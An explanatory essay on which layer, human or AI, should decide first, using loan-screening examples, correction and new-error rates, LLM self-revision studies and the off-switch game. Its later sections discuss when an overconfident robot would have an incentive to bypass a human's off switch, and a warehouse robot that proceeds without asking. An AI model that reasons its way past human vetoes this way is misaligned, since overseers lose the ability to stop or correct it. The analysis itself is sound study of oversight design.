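# Who should decide first, the human or the AI? The theory of ordering human and AI layers in a decision

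## What it means for an AI to act first or to assist

Many decisions now pass through both a person and an AI system before they take effect. The theory of ordering human and AI layers concerns which of the two should decide first and what the other should be able to do about the result. Parts of the theory predate these AI systems. Economists have studied since the 1980s how an organisation should arrange fallible people who screen the same projects, and doctors who combine two imperfect tests face much the same problem.

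Suppose a bakery applies to a bank for a loan. If the AI acts first, it approves or refuses the application, and its decision takes effect unless a loan officer reviewing the day's results reverses it. If the AI assists, the officer decides, and the AI either estimates the risk beforehand or checks the decision afterwards. The bakery could get the loan under one arrangement and not the other, even though the same officer and AI review the same application.

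Banks already use elements of both arrangements. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that AI tools score business borrowers and draft loan memos before bankers see the request, often at banks that have not updated their own rules. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment closer to AI assistance, in which loan officers made the decisions with an AI recommendation available. They decided more accurately and more fairly when encouraged to question it.

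A *layer* is one stage of a decision process, human or AI, that receives a case or a provisional decision and passes on its own decision. A *backstop* is a later layer that can catch, reverse or complete what an earlier layer decided, like the officer who reviews the AI's results. An *assistant* informs or checks another layer's decision without holding *final authority*, the right to determine the outcome.

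The bank can make two kinds of mistake. It can lend to a bakery that will default (acting wrongly), or refuse a bakery that would have repaid (wrongly failing to act). Sah and Stiglitz (1985) built their theory of organisations in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* on these two mistakes, calling the rejection of a good project a Type I error and the acceptance of a bad one a Type II error. The plain names are safer, because readers from medical testing, where a false alarm is normally the Type I error, will probably expect the opposite numbering.

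"Doing nothing" can also mean two things. It can mean that a layer leaves the incoming decision unchanged, which is called *pass-through*, or that no one at the bank acts on the application at all. The second case yields the *inaction payoff*, *s*, which is roughly zero for a loan that nobody makes.

### Timing, sight and authority

Saying that the AI "goes first" can mean that it forms a judgement before the officer does, that the officer sees its judgement before reaching their own, or that its judgement is final unless someone intervenes. These tend to go together in practice, which is presumably why one phrase covers them all, but a bank can change any one without changing the other two. Sah and Stiglitz already made similar distinctions in their account of an organisation's "architecture", which includes how decision-making authority is distributed, who gathers what information, and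 who communicates what to whom.

Suppose the officer has final authority, and neither the officer nor the AI sees the other's view until both are on record. The AI could score the bakery the night before the officer opens the file or the night after, and only the timing would differ.

Now fix the timing and change what the officer sees. The AI scores the bakery overnight and the officer decides in the morning. The score can be printed on the cover of the file, or it can sit in an envelope that the officer opens only after writing down a provisional answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, set up this comparison with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. In the "one-step" workflow the X-ray and the AI's estimates appeared together. In the "two-step" workflow the software hid the estimates until the radiologist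 had entered provisional diagnoses, and then allowed revisions. The radiologist had the last word in both, and only the moment of disclosure moved. (What that does to people's judgement is a question for experiments, and there are many.)

Someone can see the first decision without knowing who or what made it. In the mammography study *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second readers always saw the first reader's marks. For half of the 220 women, they also knew whether the marks came from an AI or another radiologist, and for the other half they did not. A loan officer could see a verdict of "refuse" without knowing whether it came from a colleague or a program.

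Final authority can change even when the order of the steps and the information each party sees stay the same. Suppose an AI scores a bakery's loan application overnight, and a loan officer sees the score and writes a verdict in the morning. The bank could treat the officer's verdict as binding, or it could refuse every application that scores below a cutoff, whatever the officer writes. The officer acts after the AI under both policies, but under the second has no final authority over applications below the cutoff.

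Authority also comes in degrees. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a car's route planner. The driver may only be able to accept or reject a single route (trivial monitoring), may choose among several routes at the end (endpoint action), or may exchange questions and answers with the machine from the first choice of destination onwards (involved interaction). At the bank, an officer who can only stop loans can prevent a default but cannot approve a loan to a bakery that the AI has wrongly refused. If the officer and the AI go back and forth many times, it is not clear that "first" means much.

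The party that formally makes a decision may not be the one that makes it in practice. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), a lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her that it only supplied information and that its partners made the decisions. But the German court that referred the case had found that a bank receiving too low a score refuses the loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU concluded that where a score plays a determining role in the granting of credit, producing the score is itself a decision under Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. It reasoned in part that if only the bank's act counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank to explain a score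 whose workings the bank generally does not know.

Chiodo and colleagues interpret the case as one in which the bank was supposed to weigh the score but slipped into passing it on. That seems plausible, although the high rate of agreement between the bank's decisions and the scores does not prove it. A bank that studied every file carefully and found the scores reliable would also refuse nearly all the low scorers. We could distinguish the two banks only by knowing what each does when a file contains good reason to doubt the score. The court did not have to settle this because it was concerned with the effect on the applicant.

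### Two meanings of "AI-first"

Researchers use "AI-first" for quite different arrangements, and a result about one of them need not hold for another.

In experiments on advice, whether the AI acts first usually depends on when the human sees its recommendation. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI-first workflow as one that presents the AI's recommendation, after which the human chooses whether to accept it. The human also decides in a human-first workflow, but has to make a provisional decision before any recommendation appears.

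In the theory of layered decisions, "acting first" can mean that the AI makes the first decision. *Optimal Integration*, a theoretical paper that names loan screening among its applications, models a chain of layers, each of which can correct existing errors and introduce new ones, and works out which layer should have the final authority. An AI placed early in the chain makes a decision that later layers may correct, while an AI placed last makes the final decision.

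An AI *acts* first when its decision stands unless a later layer changes it, whereas AI *advice* comes first when a person sees a recommendation before deciding. The two are easy to confuse. Suppose an experiment finds that people lean too heavily on a recommendation they see early. That finding is relevant to whether an AI should decide loans with an officer as backstop, because the officer also sees what the AI decided. But in the experiment nothing happens until the person answers, while at the bank the AI's decision takes effect if the officer does nothing. A tired or absent officer would therefore let the AI's decision stand, whereas if the AI only advised, the loan would be delayed.

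Sen and Jakkaraju (2025), in *When Should AI Follow?*, apply "AI-first" to the common practice in which an AI generates options or drafts and people then select and refine them. The AI moves first but supplies material rather than a verdict. Radiologists' terms also conflict. In *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography*, AI as "second reader" is an assistant, since a radiologist reads the images alone and then rereads them with the AI's analysis. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* also covers programmes in which the AI is an independent second reader, closer to a colleague, and produces its own reading alongside the human one. It distinguishes these from programmes in which the AI decides how many humans, if any, will read an image, and from those in which the AI only annotates the image and humans keep full authority.

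### When order can matter

Sometimes the order doesn't affect the outcome. Suppose 1,000 businesses apply for loans and 800 of them would repay. The AI approves 90% of the good applicants and 20% of the bad ones, while the loan officer approves 80% of the good and 10% of the bad. Suppose also that their errors are independent and that neither changes its verdict in response to the other's.

Suppose the bank lends only if both the AI and the officer approve. With the AI first, 720 good and 40 bad applicants reach the officer, who approves 576 of the good and 4 of the bad. With the officer first, 640 good and 20 bad applicants reach the AI, which also approves 576 of the good and 4 of the bad. The same businesses get loans in either order, because a business gets a loan exactly when both approve, regardless of who decides first. The order also doesn't affect who gets a loan if one approval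 is enough.

This holds however unequal the two layers are. Ficco and Karamychev (2005), in *Evaluation Problem versus Selection Problem in Organizational Structures*, report that when evaluation costs nothing, this is the standard result in the literature that followed Sah and Stiglitz. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* derives the equivalent for two medical tests: swapping them changes only the expected cost of testing, not the value of the diagnostic information.

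| Rule and order | Good loans made | Bad loans made | Files the officer reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must approve, AI first | 576 | 4 | 760 |
| Both must approve, officer first | 576 | 4 | 1,000 |
| Last layer decides, officer last | 640 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Last layer decides, AI last | 720 | 40 | 1,000 |

Order matters partly because it affects cost. When both must approve, the second layer reads only the files the first has approved. If the AI goes first, the officer reads 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76% of the files. If the officer's time costs $50 a file and the AI's costs $1, the bank spends $39,000 per 1,000 files with the AI first and $50,660 with the officer first, and it approves the same loans either way.

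A first layer that approves fewer files also leaves less work for the next one. *One or two serological assay testing strategy for diagnosis of HBV* estimates this effect for hepatitis tests in a model population of 10,000. Reversing the order of two assays did not change the accuracy, but at infection rates of up to 3–5% the laboratory needed an extra 700 to 1,000 tests when the assay with more false positives went first, because each false positive required a second test.

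Order also matters when the layers have unequal authority. The lower half of the table shows the crudest version, in which the last layer's verdict prevails. The AI and the officer disagree on 260 of the 1,000 applications, and swapping their order reverses the outcome of each. When the AI goes last, the bank makes 80 more good loans and 20 more bad ones, so whether it gains depends on how much a default costs compared with a missed good loan.

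Officers may also react to the AI's approval, whereas the calculation assumed that they judge a file the same way with or without it. Suppose that officers relax after an AI approval and let through 15% of the bad applicants who reach them instead of 10%. With the AI first, the bank now makes 6 bad loans instead of 4. With the officer first, there is no AI approval to react to, and the number stays at 4. If officers instead looked harder after an AI approval, putting the AI first would lead to fewer than 4 bad loans.

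The symmetry can also fail when the task is to pick one option out of many. Suppose the bank has money for only one loan. One layer draws up a shortlist, and the other picks from it with no other information about the first layer's assessments. Ficco and Karamychev prove that the more accurate screener should then go first. If that screener rates an applicant poorly, no favourable rating from the weaker screener could outweigh it, so the applicant can safely be left off the list. If the weaker screener goes first, a strict shortlist may exclude someone the better screener would have chosen, while a generous one hides the weaker screener's ratings, which would have helped to break ties. If the two can communicate perfectly, the order again makes no difference. The proof leaves out the cost of screening, and they note that an expensive, accurate screener might still belong at the end, where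 there are fewer applicants to assess.

*Optimal Integration* reaches the opposite result and puts the higher-quality layer later. The two results are consistent because the second layer has different powers in each model. In the shortlist model, it can't bring back a bakery that was dropped from the shortlist, while in *Optimal Integration* a later layer can still correct an earlier mistake.

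## Layer quality: corrections weighed against new errors

In *Optimal Integration*, the economist Hongda Zhong of the University of Texas at Dallas ranks the layers of a chain by the ratio of their ability to correct errors to the new errors they make. Layers with a higher ratio belong later.

The *layer quality* is *c/e*, the correction rate divided by the new-error rate. The *correction rate*, *c*, is the chance that a layer turns a wrong incoming decision into a right one. The *new-error rate*, *e*, is the chance that it turns a right incoming decision into a wrong one. The ordering rule for two layers follows from these definitions.

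### Two layers in two orders

Suppose a share *p* of the incoming decisions is wrong. A layer fails to correct a fraction 1 − c of these, and it spoils a fraction e of the right ones. The share of wrong decisions it passes on is therefore

p′ = p(1 − c) + (1 − p)e

If layer A goes first and layer B second, A's p′ becomes B's p. Working this out for both orders and subtracting one from the other leaves very little:

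error(A then B) − error(B then A) = c_A·e_B − c_B·e_A

A should go first when the right-hand side is negative, that is, when c_A/e_A is smaller than c_B/e_B. So the lower-quality layer goes first. The right-hand side doesn't depend on the incoming error rate p, so the bank can choose the order without knowing how many of the incoming decisions are wrong.

Suppose the bank's old scorecard makes provisional decisions on 1,000 loan applications and gets half of them wrong. The AI corrects 60% of the wrong decisions it receives and spoils 10% of the right ones, so its quality is 6. The loan officer corrects 40% and spoils 4%, for a quality of 10.

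| Decisions out of 1,000 | AI, then officer | Officer, then AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at the start | 500 | 500 |
| First layer corrects | 300 | 200 |
| First layer spoils | 50 | 20 |
| Wrong after the first layer | 250 | 320 |
| Second layer corrects | 100 | 192 |
| Second layer spoils | 30 | 68 |
| Wrong at the end | 180 | 196 |

Putting the officer last leaves 18.0% of decisions wrong, compared with 19.6% when the AI goes last. In the better order, the AI lowers the error rate by 25 percentage points and the officer by only 7. A manager who compared these reductions would probably want to give the AI the last word, even though that order leaves more decisions wrong.

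The officer's 7 points look small partly because the AI has already removed most of the errors, but the AI also removes more errors than the officer whichever goes first. *Optimal Integration* makes the more general point that the final layer has the highest quality but may not reduce errors the most, and that its role depends on adding as few new errors as possible.

### Why new errors weigh most at the end

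Sorting the final errors by source shows what the officer contributes by going last. In both orders, 120 of the scorecard's original errors remain because neither layer corrects them. The AI or the officer introduced the rest.

If the AI goes first, it introduces 50 new errors, and the officer corrects 20 of them. The officer also introduces 30 errors that no one reviews, so 60 new errors remain in the final results. If the officer goes first, the AI corrects 12 of the officer's 20 new errors but introduces 68 of its own, leaving 76. The layer that introduces more errors should go where a later layer can still correct them.

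The same reasoning explains why p drops out. If the scorecard was wrong, the order matters only through the chance that the first layer corrects the decision and the second makes it wrong again, which is 0.6 × 0.04 = 2.4% with the AI first and 0.4 × 0.1 = 4% with the officer first. If the scorecard was right, the order matters only through the chance that the first layer makes the decision wrong and the second corrects it, which is 4% with the AI first and 2.4% with the officer first. Putting the AI first is better by 1.6 percentage points in both cases, so the mix of right and wrong scorecard decisions makes no difference.

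Layer quality also has a meaning for a layer on its own. If the same layer processed its own output over and over, the share of right decisions would settle at c/(c + e). *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives this limit for language models that repeatedly revise their answers. The AI in the example would settle at 14.3% wrong and the officer at 9.1%. In a single pass the AI covers 70% of the distance to its limit, and the officer covers 44%. The AI moves decisions quickly towards a mediocre level, which is most useful early on, and the officer moves them slowly towards a better one. (A layer does harm if the error rate it receives is already below its limit, so a bank also has to ask whether to include it at all.)

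The rule extends to longer chains. If two neighbouring layers are in the wrong order, swapping them lowers the error rate at that point, and later layers preserve part of the improvement. Repeating such swaps sorts the whole chain from lowest quality to highest. This requires that c + e be less than 1 for each layer, meaning that the layer is more likely to end up right when it receives a right decision than when it receives a wrong one, and a layer for which this was false would be very unusual.

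### Measured corrections and new errors

Some researchers now report the two rates separately for language models. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) answer test questions and then reconsider their answers without any new information. The tests were BoolQ (yes/no questions about a text), GSM8K (school-level maths problems) and Corr2Cause (inferring causes from correlations). Each quality below is Zhang's correction rate divided by the new-error rate.

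| Model and test | Wrong at first | c | e | c/e | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 14.2% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 15 | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 10.7% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 6.4 | −1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 82.6% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 1.8 | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 20.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 11 | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 33.4% | 40.1% | 3.3% | 12 | +11.2 |
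| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 35.8% | 26.5% | 3.4% | 7.8 | +7.3 |

The layer with the lowest quality gained the most accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B started with 83% of its answers wrong, so it had many errors to correct and few right answers to spoil. Llama-3.1-70B also corrected 35% of its errors and was much less likely to spoil a right answer, but it lost accuracy because nearly 90% of its answers were right to begin with. The models in the table revised their own work on different tests, so we can't use it to decide how to order them in a chain, but it does show that the change in accuracy is a poor substitute for c/e.

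Accuracy before and after a layer isn't enough to determine its quality either. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) revisits a 2024 test by Huang and colleagues in which GPT-4 got 191 of 200 maths problems right at first and 183 after reconsidering them. It may have corrected none of its 9 errors and spoiled 8 right answers, or corrected all 9 and spoiled 17, so its quality could have been anything from 0 to about 11. Measuring c/e requires recording each answer before and after the layer.

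Even with such records, the ratio is unstable when new errors are rare. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, told models whether their previous answer to a four-choice maths question was right, but not what the right answer was. Llama-3.1-405B corrected 16.8% of its wrong answers and kept 99.9% of its right ones, which gives a quality of 168. But the 99.9% has a margin of 0.1 points, so the quality could be as low as about 84 or have no upper limit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected 37.2% and kept 97.3%, for a quality of about 14.

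If those rates carried over to a chain, Llama would belong after Claude, although it repairs fewer than half as many errors. A layer that rarely changes anything adds few errors at the end of a chain, but it also corrects few errors in any position, so layer quality can be used to decide where to put a layer but not to measure how useful it is.

### Generative AI as the final decider

*Optimal Integration* also concludes that the case for putting an AI last in the chain is stronger if the AI can generate content. This order would save expensive human work, but it risks hallucination, where the AI produces plausible but false content.

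The two rates may explain why both could be true. Suppose the incoming decision is a loan memo with a recommendation. An AI that can only flag a faulty memo needs someone else to correct it, whereas a generative model can rewrite the memo itself, so its correction rate, c, is higher. But it can also replace a sound memo with an invented one, which raises its rate of new errors, e.

In the bank example, the AI becomes the better choice to go last only if it makes fewer new errors than it does now. With e at 0.1, even an AI that corrected every wrong decision would have a quality of 10, which only ties with the officer. If its c stays at 0.6, the AI is the better choice once its e falls below 0.06. At an e of 0.05, for example, its quality is 12, and officer then AI leaves 16.2% of decisions wrong, compared with 16.6% for AI then officer.

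Suppose the bank replaces this AI with a generative model that corrects more errors (c = 0.8) but also hallucinates more (e = 0.09). Its quality is 8.9, so the officer should go last again. The final error rate is 12.1% with the officer last and 12.5% with the AI last. Both rates are well below those with the previous AI in either order, so the new AI is more useful to the bank even though it should no longer decide last.

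Generative systems tend to rewrite text unnecessarily. *CLFEC* (2026), which tests AI correction of professional writing in Chinese, includes error-free passages that need no edits. With one standard set-up, DeepSeek-V3.2 made 1.094 edits per 100 characters on these passages, compared with 0.391 when it worked as an agent. Some of these edits may have been harmless rewording, so the figures do not measure the new-error rate e, but they suggest that a model's set-up can change e a good deal.

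The wording of the instruction also matters. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for reconsidering their BoolQ answers. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. Stronger pressure to change the answer added more harmful changes than helpful ones. A bank that wants an AI as the last layer should probably not tell it to be critical, or should at least measure the effect of doing so.

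Tao and colleagues compared human and AI revisers by giving both the same two-step task. People revised less often than the models, and a larger share of their revisions were improvements. On the maths questions, people's average accuracy rose from 83% to 88% when they revised. The accuracy of GPT-5.2, one of the AI models, fell from 84.2% to 83.1%.

That looks like a case for putting people last, but I would not lean on it heavily.

  

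The people were non-expert crowdworkers, and newer models have since replaced those tested. The instruction also asked revisers to agree or disagree with the earlier answer. In a separate film-review rating task, a neutral instruction sharply reduced how often the models changed an answer and removed part of the damage.

### Rates that change with what came before

The algebra assumes that each layer has the same c and e wherever it stands and whatever it receives. This was not true of the AI revisers in Tao and colleagues' experiment, which tended to improve answers from weaker sources and damage answers from sources as good as themselves or better. Human revisers did no net harm to answers from nearly all sources, including sources more accurate than they were. An AI's quality as a layer may therefore depend on what precedes it, so a measurement taken after one source may not apply after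 another.

Reitich tested two small language models on 500 arithmetic problems. Working alone, Llama 3.2 solved 83.8% of the problems and Mistral solved 34.6%. When Llama answered after receiving Mistral's worked solutions, its accuracy fell to 67.4%. When Mistral answered after receiving Llama's, it reached 85.2%, so the pair did far better with the weaker solver last. Mistral's bad solutions may have misled Llama, while Mistral mostly followed Llama's good ones, but the counts don't establish this. Either way, how well a layer decides alone can be a bad guide to how well it handles someone else's decision.

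Material that accompanies a decision can also change the rates. In another of Reitich's experiments, Llama 3.2 revised the same 357 working programs under two conditions. It broke 28 of them, a new-error rate of 7.8%, when it received only the task and the program. It broke 100, or 28.0%, when it also received material from Mistral that was meant to help.

People's rates of correction and new error also change. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. A second layer may also treat the first verdict as evidence instead of just checking it.

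Some errors are also harder to correct than others, so an average rate can mislead when the mix of cases changes. Reitich estimated one c and one e from arithmetic problems at five levels of complexity and used them to predict accuracy on new problems. The predictions were off by 0.8 points on average when the new problems had the same mix of levels, and by 7.1 points when they all came from one level. Separate rates for each level reduced the 7.1-point error to 3.8 points.

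Reitich also checked whether the rates of two successive steps combine as the algebra predicts. Overall they came fairly close, but in one test the prediction differed from the final accuracy by 12 points on simultaneous equations and by 11 on the most complex arithmetic. In the bank example, the choice of order makes a difference of only 1.6 points. Because prediction errors can be much larger than that, a bank would do better to test both orders on a sample of applications than to rely on a small difference in c/e.

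### Mistakes that differ in cost

The rule counts every wrong decision equally. Arguably, spoiling a right decision is worse than failing to correct a wrong one, because the bank has then caused the harm itself. Zhang proposes a formula for this, in which a weight λ sets how much a new error counts relative to a correction, but the experiments use only equal weights.

Such a weight can make a layer not worth having, but it can't change the best order of two layers with fixed rates. In the bank example, putting the AI first is better by 1.6 points both for applications the scorecard got right and for those it got wrong, so it remains the better order when one group is given more weight.

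A difference in cost between bad loans and missed loans is more serious, because the two layers may have different strengths. Suppose half the applicants would repay and half would default. Among those who would repay, both layers have their original rates, so putting the officer last is better by 1.6 points, but among those who would default, the AI's new-error rate is only 0.05, so putting the AI last is better by 0.4 points.

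The officer should go last if both mistakes cost the same, but the AI should go last if a default costs more than four times as much as a missed good loan. Averaged over all applicants, the AI's quality is 8 and the officer's is 10 whatever a default costs, so the simple rule would always put the officer last. The bank needs separate rates for good and bad applicants, and has to weight the results by what each mistake costs.

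### When both layers miss the same cases

We have assumed so far that the officer corrects 40% of wrong decisions, including those the AI has just failed to correct. This is optimistic if both rely on the same accounts and credit history.

Suppose instead that the 200 scorecard errors the officer can correct are all among the 300 that the AI can correct. If the AI goes first, the officer can't correct any of the 200 original errors that remain. If the officer goes first, the AI can correct only another 100. Either way, 200 original errors remain instead of 120, and the final error rate rises to 26.0% with the officer last and 27.6% with the AI last. The overlap makes the second layer much less useful, but putting the officer last is still better.

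*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) finds that overlapping errors are similarly harmful when a person combines their own numerical forecast with an AI's. The more the two forecasts err in the same direction, the better the AI's signal must be, or the noisier the person's own, for the combination to be a reliable improvement.

The ordering rule fails if the officer misses the errors that the AI introduces. Suppose that, at the original rates, the AI's new errors all occur in files with no visible sign of trouble. In such a file, the officer would let a correct refusal stand, but would also let an approval stand if the AI had wrongly changed the refusal to one. With the AI first, the final errors are now 120 original ones, all 50 of the AI's new ones and 30 of the officer's, or 20.0% of decisions. With the officer first, the error rate is still 19.6%, so the officer should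 now go first despite having the higher quality.

Measuring the officer's performance in second place would not reveal the problem. The officer corrects 80 of the AI's 250 wrong decisions, or 32%, and still spoils 4% of the right ones, which gives a quality of 8, still higher than the AI's 6. The better order again depends on the incoming error rate. If the scorecard got 30% of decisions wrong instead of half, the officer-first order would win by more, with an error rate of 16.2% against 17.4%. If it got more than 60% wrong, the AI should go first.

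This reversal depends on the AI catching most of the officer's new errors. If it missed all 20, the officer-first order would end at 20.8%, and the officer should go last again. The bank therefore needs to know how often each layer catches the mistakes the other introduces. It can find this out only by recording the decision on each application before and after every layer.

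## Doing nothing as the benchmark

Even in the best order, two layers can do worse than one of them alone, or than neither. Comparing a layer with pass-through, which leaves the scorecard's decisions unchanged, shows whether that layer should be included. The inaction payoff, s, determines the value of letting one layer stop another.

### When to leave a decision alone

If a share p of the incoming decisions is wrong, a layer corrects a share pc of all decisions and spoils a share (1 − p)e. It lowers the error rate only if it corrects more than it spoils, which means that

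p > e/(c + e)

The AI (c = 0.6, e = 0.1) therefore helps only if more than 14.3% of the decisions it receives are wrong. For the loan officer (c = 0.4, e = 0.04), the threshold is 9.1%. Each threshold equals that layer's long-run limit, so an error rate that starts below the limit rises towards it.

| Scorecard decisions wrong | After the AI alone | After the officer alone | After the AI, then the officer |
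|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.5% | 6.8% | 10.4% |
| 12% | 13.6% | 10.7% | 11.6% |
| 30% | 19.0% | 20.8% | 14.6% |

The bank should use neither layer when the starting error rate is below 9.1%, the officer alone from 9.1% to 14.3%, and the AI followed by the officer above 14.3%. Because c + e is below 1 for the officer, a lower error rate going into the officer's layer always means a lower one coming out. Putting the AI first therefore helps exactly when it lowers the rate the officer receives, which happens only above 14.3%. The AI never lowers the rate below 14.3%, so enough errors always remain for the officer to be worth using.

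The threshold depends only on the layer's quality, c/e, because e/(c + e) equals 1/(1 + c/e). The AI's quality of 6 gives a threshold of one in seven, and the officer's quality of 10 gives one in eleven. The same ratio therefore determines both which layer goes last and which one the bank should drop first as the incoming decisions improve.

A layer can start to do harm without getting worse. If the bank replaces a scorecard that is wrong 30% of the time with one that is wrong 12% of the time, it should remove the AI that was previously its most productive layer. The threshold also explains why Llama-3.1-70B lost accuracy in Zhang's BoolQ test. Only 10.7% of its first answers were wrong, which is below the 13.4% threshold calculated from its rates. Llama-3.1-8B had a much higher threshold on GSM8K, 35.3%, but its initial error rate was far above that.

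The threshold also rises if the bank considers spoiling a right decision worse than leaving a wrong one. If it counts a new error as twice as bad as a missed correction, the incoming error rate must exceed 25% for the AI alone to improve on doing nothing, and 16.7% for the officer alone.

### The off-switch game

Pass-through requires that someone has already made a decision. But often the AI is proposing something new, and the alternative is to do nothing.

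*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces this situation to a game between a robot and a human. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act immediately, which is worth U to the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell the human what it proposes and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what U is. In the simplest version, the human knows U and never makes a mistake.

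If the robot acts at once, it can expect the average value of U. If it waits for a perfect human, it gets U whenever U is positive and 0 otherwise. Waiting can't be worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could fall on either side of zero, even if it is fairly confident that the act is good. Waiting helps because the human's choice gives the robot information about U, and the robot loses nothing by waiting for it.

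Whether asking the human helps depends on the robot's uncertainty and the human's competence. A robot certain of U would gain nothing by asking a perfect human and would lose something by asking an imperfect one. If the off switch were triggered at random, the robot could never do better by waiting than by choosing the better of acting and switching itself off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the human communicates preferences to the robot. In that model, the robot never bypasses a fully rational human, but it defers to a less than rational one only if the robot is uncertain. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking to tasks with many steps and recovers the off-switch game as a special case.

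Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when a robot has an incentive to leave its off switch alone. Because the robot and the human have the same goal, this incentive equals the value of the veto to the human, as long as the robot's beliefs about U are accurate. An overconfident robot would undervalue the veto. For example, if U has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, a human who makes the wrong veto decision 5% of the time still adds 0.31 to the outcome. A robot that believed the standard deviation was 0.5 would calculate that the same human subtracts 0.05, and would have an incentive to bypass them.

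### How much a veto is worth

The zero payoff for switching off costs the model no generality, because only the difference between acting and not acting affects the choice. It does make it easy to forget that inaction is worth different amounts in different circumstances. With a general inaction payoff s, a perfect human veto adds

E[max(U, s)] − max(E[U], s)

where E stands for the average over everything U might turn out to be. The first term is what the AI and the human achieve together. The second is what the AI would achieve alone by choosing whichever of acting and doing nothing looked better on average.

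Suppose each loan the AI wants to make is worth U to the bank, where U is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 2. An ordinary refusal leaves the bank with s = 0. If the bank could immediately invest the money elsewhere and earn 1, then s = 1. If the applicant already has a loan from the bank and will default on it without the new one, refusing might cost the bank 3, so s = −3.

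| Inaction payoff s | Chance the loan is worse than inaction | A perfect veto adds | Rate of random errors at which the veto stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.80 | 50% |
| 0 | 31% | 0.40 | 22% |
| −3 | 2.3% | 0.02 | 0.4% |

In the last column, the officer makes the wrong choice at the same rate whether a loan is marginal or disastrous. When s = 0, this officer can err more than a fifth of the time before the bank would do better to let the AI lend unchecked. When s = −3, the bank would do better without the officer even at an error rate of one in 240.

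When s = −3, very few loans are worse than doing nothing, and those that are tend to be only slightly worse. A correct veto saves about 0.7 on average, while a wrong one loses about 4.1 because it stops a loan that would have kept the borrower afloat. When s = 0, a correct veto saves about 1.3 and a wrong one loses about 2.0, and the officer also finds thirteen times as many loans that deserve a veto.

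The value of the veto also falls in the other direction. If s rises to 2, the AI on its own should do nothing, and the officer's job is to pick out the loans worth making. A perfect officer again adds 0.40. A backstop is therefore worth most when doing nothing is about as good as the AI's act is expected to be, because the AI's best guess then leaves the most doubt about which is better.

The veto also adds more when the AI's acts vary more in value. At s = 0, reducing the standard deviation of U from 2 to 1 cuts the gain from a perfect veto from 0.40 to 0.08. A bank might reasonably stop using an officer for small, uniform loans but keep one for large, unusual loans with the same average profit.

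### People who err less when more is at stake

Errors that are independent of the stakes are a harsh assumption. A loan officer who is unsure about a marginal application may still notice an obviously ruinous one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore modelled a "noisily rational" human who lets an act go ahead with probability

1/(1 + exp(−U/β))

The number β measures how noisy the human's judgement is. At β = 0 the human is perfect, and as β grows the choice approaches a coin toss. At β = 1, the human makes the wrong choice 27% of the time when the act is 1 better or worse than doing nothing, but only 5% of the time when the difference is 3.

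They prove that if U is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the veto is worth

σ² × (average slope of the human's response) − |μ| × (chance that the human overrides the AI)

The slope is the increase in the chance of permission for a small increase in U, so it measures how closely the human's choices track what the act is worth. The second term is the loss the veto would cause if the overrides came at random. For the loans above, with s = 0 and β = 1, the average slope is 0.14 and the chance of an override is 35%, so the veto is worth 4 × 0.14 − 1 × 0.35 = 0.21.

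This officer makes the wrong choice on about 20% of loans. An officer who was wrong just as often, but was equally likely to err whatever the stakes, would add only 0.03. A backstop's overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to its value, and a bank would learn more by checking whether the officer's mistakes were expensive.

A human who makes fewer mistakes when the stakes are higher can still do harm with a veto. With s = −3, the same noisily rational officer (now comparing U with −3) makes mistakes on only 6% of loans but still lowers the average outcome by 0.08. In the paper's own example of a veto that shouldn't exist, a self-driving car takes a toddler to preschool alone. The car is fairly sure what it ought to do and the toddler has little idea, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

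A competent adult can be in the toddler's position if they can't see the danger. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors have detected a failing bracket that the operator can't see from the floor. The fast grab is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, and the operator thinks there is a 30% chance that it isn't. The operator therefore values the grab at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, which is more than the zero from stopping, and would let it proceed. Asking reduces the payoff by 100, so a robot that expects to get permission doesn't ask, and the shelf comes down.

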